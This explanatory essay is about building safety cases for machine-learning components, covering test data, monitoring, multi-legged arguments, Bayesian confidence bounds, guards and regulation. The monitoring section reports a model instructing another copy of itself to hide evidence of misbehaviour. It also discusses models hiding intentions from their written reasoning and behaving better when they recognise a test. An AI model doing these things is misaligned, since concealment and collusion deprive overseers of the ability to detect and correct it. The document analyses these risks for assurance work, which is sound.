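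One response is to build tests from real use. With users' consent, a team could take recorded conversations, remove personal details and the model's last reply, and let a new model continue from there. The comparison by Smith and colleagues supports this approach, since prompts written by real developers looked much more genuine than invented ones. But a recording can't show what the user or another program would have done after a different reply. Ordinary conversations also contain few opportunities for serious harm, so a team would need a great many of them, or would have to alter some and risk making them look artificial.

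SWE-bench also shows that real material needs as much checking as invented material, though for different faults. Its tasks looked genuine because they came from real bug reports, but their solutions were public and ended up in training data. Its hidden tests were too strict because engineers had written them to check one particular fix, after discussions that the model never saw.

Smith and colleagues mention a measurement that requires no judgement about the model's intentions. A team can give the model the same task several times, varying how obvious it is that the task is an evaluation, and compare its behaviour. If the model misbehaves less when the evaluation is more obvious, the score on an obvious test is too favourable. If misbehaviour stays the same, that is some reassurance, but only if the least obvious version could convince the model that it was not being tested.

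### Watching a model in use

The third argument is based on monitoring. The developers observe the model in use, find its behaviour acceptable, and can react if that changes. Goemans and colleagues use this argument for new kinds of cyberattack, because nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of. They ask for evidence that the monitoring is adequate, that the team will revise the safety case in response to new findings, and that the developer can take the model offline quickly. They also give two reasons for doubt. Harm may spread faster than people can respond, particularly if anyone can download the model and run it unmonitored, and developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

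A more basic problem is that the record is hard to interpret. OpenAI told METR about incidents it found while monitoring its staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol. In some, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI caught and reported these incidents, because this suggests that worse tendencies would also be found. METR also said it could become *more* concerned if future models showed far fewer such incidents, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

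This is a reasonable reading, but it makes the evidence awkward to use. A log with many incidents shows that the model misbehaves, but a log with few may mean either that the model has improved or that the monitor has stopped detecting its misbehaviour. For the car, the share of failures that people notice should be fairly stable, because the car doesn't conceal its failures to detect pedestrians. With a language model, that share may fall as the model becomes more capable, and last year's estimate would then be too high.

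Developers can cause such a fall themselves by penalising a model whenever its written reasoning reveals a bad intention, because the model may learn to leave the intention out and act on it anyway. The monitor then becomes part of the training and loses its value as an independent check, as a test set does when a team tunes against it. METR therefore counts it in OpenAI's favour that the company avoids training on this reasoning.

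Monitoring is also difficult at scale. Suppose ten in every million conversations involve deception, and a monitor catches 99% of those but also flags 1% of honest ones. For every million conversations, it will flag about 10,000, of which about ten are deceptive. Reviewers can check 10,000 clips of a car at a crossing by looking at who was there, but they may be unable to tell which ten of 10,000 conversations were deceptive, because they lack the same ground truth that the monitor's designers lacked.

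A team can estimate how much a monitor misses by planting misbehaviour in the logs and counting how much the monitor flags. If it flags 180 of 200 planted cases, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 85% to 93%. The labels on the planted cases are certain because people wrote the cases or trained a model to produce them, but for the same reason the interval applies only to misbehaviour of that sort. METR believes that a conventional evaluation before release can't establish whether a model has merely become better at evading its monitors, and that outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to check.

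## Combining the evidence into one safety case

A team may support a safety claim with carefully collected training data, a good test score and a year of road trials, each with its own weaknesses. Safety engineers call each line of reasoning for the same claim an argument leg. Two legs can justify much more confidence than one, but only if they would fail for different reasons.

### The two legs of a nuclear software case

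The British nuclear regulator, ONR, expects the safety case for software in safety-critical parts of a plant to have two legs, or lines of argument. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), which Adelard wrote for ONR, describes both legs and discusses how they would apply to machine learning.

The first leg is production excellence, which means showing that the developer did every stage of the work well, from the specification to the commissioned system. This requires design practices that follow accepted standards, a modern quality management system, and a testing programme that checks every function. The second leg is independent confidence-building measures. People independent of the developer check the finished software, preferably with different methods, review how the developer designed and produced it, and assess the testing programme.

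The descriptions of the two legs in ONR's principles suggest where each kind of data belongs, though the principles do not assign datasets to legs. Training data belongs mainly in the first leg, production excellence, because its quality reflects how the developer built the system. Tuning data also belongs there, as does the developer's own test data, because production excellence includes testing. The second leg needs test data that the developer did not choose, label or see, and validation data from the place of use.

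Handing a test set to an outside assessor doesn't make the data independent of the developer. Adelard warns that if a developer splits one collection of images into training and test sets, testing can't reveal deficiencies common to both.

Some of the second leg's requirements are also hard to apply to a learned component. The detector has too many possible inputs for a "complete" check. Part of its specification is in its training images, and the 2021 ONR study leaves open how to check that part.

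### What each leg claims

Adelard's main doubt in 2021 applied to conventional software as well. It could not tell exactly what either leg was supposed to establish. "Excellence in all aspects of production" might refer only to the process, or it might mean that the finished product is excellent too. ONR's guidance concentrates on weaknesses in the process and accepts that defects may remain. It describes the second leg in one place as a thorough assessment of fitness for purpose, and in another as a collection of techniques, which might cover much less. Adelard identified three readings:

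| Reading | What production excellence establishes | What the independent measures establish | Consequence for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two full arguments | The software is fit for purpose | The same, by different means | The developer's evidence must be sufficient alone, and so must the outsiders' |
| One full argument and one targeted check | The software is fit for purpose | The places where it looked vulnerable are sound | Outsiders concentrate on suspected weaknesses, such as half-hidden pedestrians |
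| Process, then product | The process and the documents it produced are excellent | The software is fit for purpose | The outside test has to support the whole claim about performance |

The third reading fits training data best, because good images are a reason to expect good performance but can't establish it.

The readings also lead to different plans for the second leg. If it is to be a full argument of its own, there is a case for outsiders choosing their tests without knowing what the developer found, so that they don't share the developer's blind spots. If it is a targeted check, the outsiders need to know what the developer found. Adelard suggests that the second approach may sometimes be better, even though it is less independent.

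Adelard attributes much of the confusion to a missing rationale. Standards recommend more techniques for more critical software, but little theory connects a technique to a property such as the failure rate. The experts who wrote the standards relied on experience with earlier systems. A practice can also improve systems on average without having improved the one under assessment.

Little of this had changed by 2026. In its updated research plan, Adelard still suggests that ONR consider replacing the two legs with more detailed claims. It judges that the nuclear industry is in the early stages of the first phase of research, which it expected in 2021 to last one to two years.

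### A flaw that defeats both legs

On the first reading, either leg would be enough if it were sound. Suppose the team thinks the first leg has a 10% chance of being unsound and the second has a 5% chance. If these doubts are independent, the chance that both legs are unsound is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%.

Now suppose one company labelled both the training images and the outsiders' test images, using the same rules. The team sees a 3% chance that the rules made labellers skip some kind of pedestrian, which would defeat both legs. This 3% is already part of the 10% and the 5%, so 7 and 2 percentage points remain for the doubts peculiar to each leg. The chance that both are unsound becomes

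0.03 + (0.07 × 0.02) / 0.97 = 3.1%

This is more than six times the earlier figure, and almost all of it comes from the labels. If the team removed every other doubt about the second leg, the total would fall only to 3.0%. If it instead hired a second labelling company with its own rules and cut the shared doubt to 1%, the total would fall to about 1.4%, even if the doubt about each leg stayed the same.

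These percentages are judgements. If both legs are unsound, the team has no good reason to think the detector is safe, though it may still be safe. The calculation also depends on the first reading. If production excellence shows only that the process was good, the outside test is the only full argument, and the doubt stays at 5%.

### Separate data, annotators and instruments

Separately collected data protects against gaps in what the developer collected. If the developer never drove past a school at the end of the school day, a second team that plans its own routes might do so. But if both teams follow the same labelling rules, the second dataset will contain the same kinds of labelling error.

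Separate annotators are less likely to repeat one another's mistakes and habits, and if they also write their own labelling rules, they may expose a bad definition of "pedestrian". But they still label the same images, so finding people the camera failed to record requires a separate sensor, preferably with a different viewpoint.

The 2021 ONR study calculates that if five independent sensors each find 90% of objects, a majority vote finds 99.1%. The study warns that a team must show that the sensors fail independently rather than assume it. Rain may degrade all of them, but their errors are likely to differ, which would make them noticeable. An object missing from the training data is worse, because every sensor may miss it every time.

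Sensors that miss the same people make a majority vote less reliable, just as labellers who share mistakes do. If half of the people each sensor misses are also missed by the other sensors, the majority vote misses about 5.1% of people instead of 0.9%.

Training several models on different subsets of the data may not help either. Adelard says that the effect is unpredictable, that each version would need its own tests, and that incorrect training data or incomplete requirements call for greater diversity.

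### A perfect score that lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems*, studied a simplified safety case with one leg based on testing and another on verification. They modelled it as a Bayesian network, which calculates how evidence for one statement should change belief in others. In one plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt to a third of what it had been. But they found that adding an entirely favourable second leg could leave less confidence than the first leg alone.

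This can happen when a test's labels are suspect. Suppose the detector misses either 1 person in 10,000, which is acceptable, or 1 in 1,000, which is not. The team thinks there is a 3% chance that the labellers accepted a model's suggestions without checking them, in both the training and the test images. If they did, the detector will always agree with the test labels, and the chance that its miss rate is acceptable is only 40%, compared with 95% if the labels are sound. Before the test, the team's overall confidence that the miss rate is acceptable is about 93%.

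The detector then agrees with the labels on all 30,000 people in the test. If the labels are sound, an acceptable detector should miss about three people and would agree perfectly only 5% of the time, whereas perfect agreement is certain if the labels are unchecked. By Bayes' theorem, the team's confidence that the labels are sound should fall to about 76%. Three recorded misses would have raised it to almost 100%, because unchecked labels could not have produced them.

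The example exaggerates by treating agreement with bad labels as certain, but a suspiciously good score is still a reason to relabel a sample of the data using a different method before adding the score to the safety case.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Another way to combine the legs is to use evidence from development to set an initial belief about the failure rate, then update that belief with evidence from operation. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior distribution, which states how plausible every possible failure rate is before the trial. No record of how a team collected and labelled its images can justify that much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference, which the 2021 ONR study explains, requires only a partial belief.

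The team starts by writing down the claims it can defend about p, the chance that the detector misses a person in one encounter. For example, the development evidence might justify 90% confidence that p is no higher than 1 in 100,000. The team can also set a lower bound on p, for example because the camera itself sometimes breaks. Infinitely many prior distributions fit these claims.

Next, the team observes n encounters without a failure, a run that has probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

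Finally, the method searches all the priors that fit the initial belief and uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim. If the claim is that p is at most 1 in 10,000, the least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000. Among the rates it could choose there, this one makes a failure-free run least likely. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000, where an unacceptable detector has the best chance of getting through the trial. If θ is the initial confidence, ε the rate to which it applies and b the rate in the claim, the result is

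confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

| Initial confidence that p is at most 1 in 100,000 | Failure-free encounters needed for 95% confidence that p is at most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 10% | 57,100 |

The zero-failure rule required about 30,000 encounters for the same bound. A team needs far fewer if it has strong development evidence, and more if it is sceptical. This 95% is the probability that the detector meets the bound, given the initial belief, which the 95% in the zero-failure rule is not.

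The team has to start with some belief in a failure rate lower than the one it wants to claim, because the method cannot increase confidence in a claim from a prior belief in that claim alone. If the claim were that p is at most 1 in 100,000, the least favourable prior would put the 90% at that rate and the 10% just above it. A failure-free run is almost equally likely at both rates, so the confidence would stay at 90% however long the car drove.

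If the floor were 1 in a million, a single failure among the 8,300 encounters would reduce the final confidence from 95% to about 17%. This is because the least favourable prior now puts the 90% at the floor, where any failure would be very unlikely. Without a floor, it would put the 90% at zero, and one failure would reduce the confidence to 0%.

The method is conservative only in how it fills in the rest of the prior. The initial belief of 90% can still be far too optimistic, and an argument from training data rarely produces a number. If people notice only one failure in five, the team needs about 41,500 encounters instead of 8,300. If the same bad labels supported the initial belief and hid failures in the trial, both the initial belief and the trial result are wrong.

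The 2021 study describes two applications to self-driving cars, both by Zhao and colleagues. One combines the method with reliability growth models and records of drivers taking over. In the other, the initial confidence comes from work during development, such as formal verification of a neural network's robustness, and successful operation then increases it. Robustness results are a better source for the initial confidence than a description of the training images because they are about the finished network, though they only cover its behavior close to inputs already chosen.

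### How far each approach would trust the evidence

The AMLAS method from York builds confidence through an explicit argument at each stage of development, including the data requirements. If the data falls short of a requirement, the team must document and justify the shortfall. Kläs and colleagues object that documenting a shortfall leaves the performance figure unchanged. A team can record that some of its test labels are probably wrong and still report the same miss rate.

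Kläs and colleagues divide their safety case into two branches. One supports the claim that the development team has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and the other supports the claim that the failure rate is below a numerical target. Existing standards set no such targets for software because its faults are systematic, meaning that the same input in the same state always produces the same output. Learned components very probably retain faults, but statistical methods can estimate how often use will trigger them, so Kläs and colleagues still want a target for these components.

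In this scheme, careful construction helps a component meet the target but is not evidence that it did. The first branch matters most when the target is easy to meet. For example, a warning device that often fails to warn may still be better than no device, so its target can be lenient. A lenient target would not justify leaving out an improvement that takes little effort.

Zhao and colleagues do count development evidence towards the number, using it to set the initial belief. In the table above, raising that belief from 50% to 90% cuts the required trial by about three-quarters. Kläs and colleagues would not count the same evidence in their numerical branch.

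Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, doubt that any such combination is enough when failures must be extremely rare. In the automated control and protection systems they take as their model, engineers typically need confidence that the system will fail less than once per billion demands. By the zero-failure rule, that would take 3 billion correctly scored demands without a failure on one unchanged system. Engineers of conventional systems get the remaining confidence from a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for learned components.

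They would therefore rely on the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards, some of which engineers can assure by conventional means. For example, a guard could limit the car's speed so that it can stop within the distance its lidar shows to be clear. Engineers have long treated bought-in software of uncertain quality in a similar way.

The usual objection is that a guard also has to perceive the road. Kläs and colleagues accept that a good architecture can reduce a system's dependence on a learned component, but think it can hardly ever remove the component from the safety-critical path. Bloomfield and Rushby largely concede this for perception. They suggest using diverse sensors and dividing the operating conditions into small, well-defined parts. They also describe a spectrum of designs in which the learned component gets anywhere from no credit to full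 credit.

A guard also needs a safe state into which it can put the system. A plant may be able to shut down safely, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway is still in danger. Adelard adds that frequent false alarms can cancel the benefit of using AI.

For moderately rare failures, the approaches are compatible. Suppose the camera model misses 1 person in 1,000 and a guard catches 99.9% of those misses. Together they miss one person in a million. A team could support the first figure with about 3,000 failure-free trials, and the second with a similar number of cases in which the camera model had missed someone.

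The second set of cases is the difficult one. Testing the guard on ordinary pedestrians is not enough, because the guard may also have trouble detecting the people the camera misses. If 1% of the camera's misses occur in conditions that always defeat the guard, the combined failure rate is about 1 in 90,000 instead of 1 in a million. A safety case that relies on a guard therefore needs less evidence about the camera, but it also needs evidence about the failures that the two share.

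### Evidence that could separate the approaches

Assessors could partly test whether development evidence should be included in the calculation by grading the data arguments for 40 similar components before release, then comparing the grades with the components' failure rates in use. If components with better arguments did not fail less often, AMLAS would provide weaker evidence of performance, and Zhao and colleagues would have little basis for a high initial belief.

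A team could use the same 40 components to test the numerical methods. If it gave each component a failure bound with 95% confidence, about two should turn out worse than their bounds. If ten did, the calculation would be leaving out an important source of error, such as faults that the test labels and the component share.

For guards, a team would need to record every failure of the learned component and whether the guard caught it. They would need another source, such as a camera at the crossing, to find the cases that both missed. A low rate of joint failures would support the architecture that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and a high rate would suggest that the guard is less independent of the learned component than it looks.

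All three comparisons depend on failures frequent enough to count. At one failure per billion demands, no trial of reasonable length would contain enough of them, so the case for Bloomfield and Rushby's caution is strongest there. Their argument is much weaker for a component that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 demands because another system backs it up.

### What regulators and standards require of data

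Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must also manage how they collect and label the data, and look for gaps and biases. The article sets no maximum label error rate and does not link data quality to a failure rate.

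These duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Article 10 does not apply directly to the pedestrian detector, because cars come under separate type-approval rules.

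ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), an international specification on AI safety in road vehicles, suits the detector better. It treats a dataset as an engineered item with a lifecycle, from requirements and design through verification and validation to maintenance. It also calls for a safety analysis of how faults in the dataset could lead to harm. This analysis is more useful for a safety case than a general demand for quality, because it can show which labelling errors matter. However, Adelard considers AI standards too immature to be a solid basis for assessing a deployed system.

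British nuclear law mostly sets goals and leaves operators to justify how they meet them. The 2021 ONR study found that the regulator's principles had a gap on data for machine learning. It recommended that data be accurate and representative, that rare events be enhanced in both training and test data, and that developers keep test data free of contamination from training. Adelard's 2026 research for the regulator concludes that nobody can yet show that learned components are as reliable as conventional technology is expected to be, so the rest of the system must tolerate their failures, or detect them and recover. This is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's position, but it isn't independent support, since Bloomfield was also the lead author of the 2021 study.

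ONR then tried out mock safety cases with industry in a 2026 regulatory sandbox. The cases had three main claims: that the requirements are sufficiently defined, that the system initially meets them, and that it will continue to meet them. The trial found no fundamental conflict with existing regulation, though ONR says the report on the trial is not a formal regulatory position.

One case concerned X-ray images of welds. One AI component would separate images with defects from those without, and another would decide which defects needed action. A human radiographer would review all the images with actionable defects but only a sample of those the AI had cleared. The target was the current industry standard, a 90% chance of detecting an actionable defect, with 95% confidence.

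Under the zero-failure rule, a test on 29 independent defects without a miss would be enough. Even that many may be hard to find, because careful manufacturing leaves few defects to learn from or test on. ONR advises teams to consider early whether synthetic data or data from other applications would be suitable. If a team used the same simulator for both training and test images, any unrealistic feature of the simulated defects could undermine both legs of the safety case.

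The developers had also trained and tested their models only on images of defects. Such a test can measure how many defects the models miss, but not how often they would raise a false alarm on a sound weld. The sampled review would catch few of the missed defects. If 20 welds had actionable defects and the AI cleared two of them, a radiographer who checked a random 5% of the cleared images would have only about a 10% chance of seeing either one.
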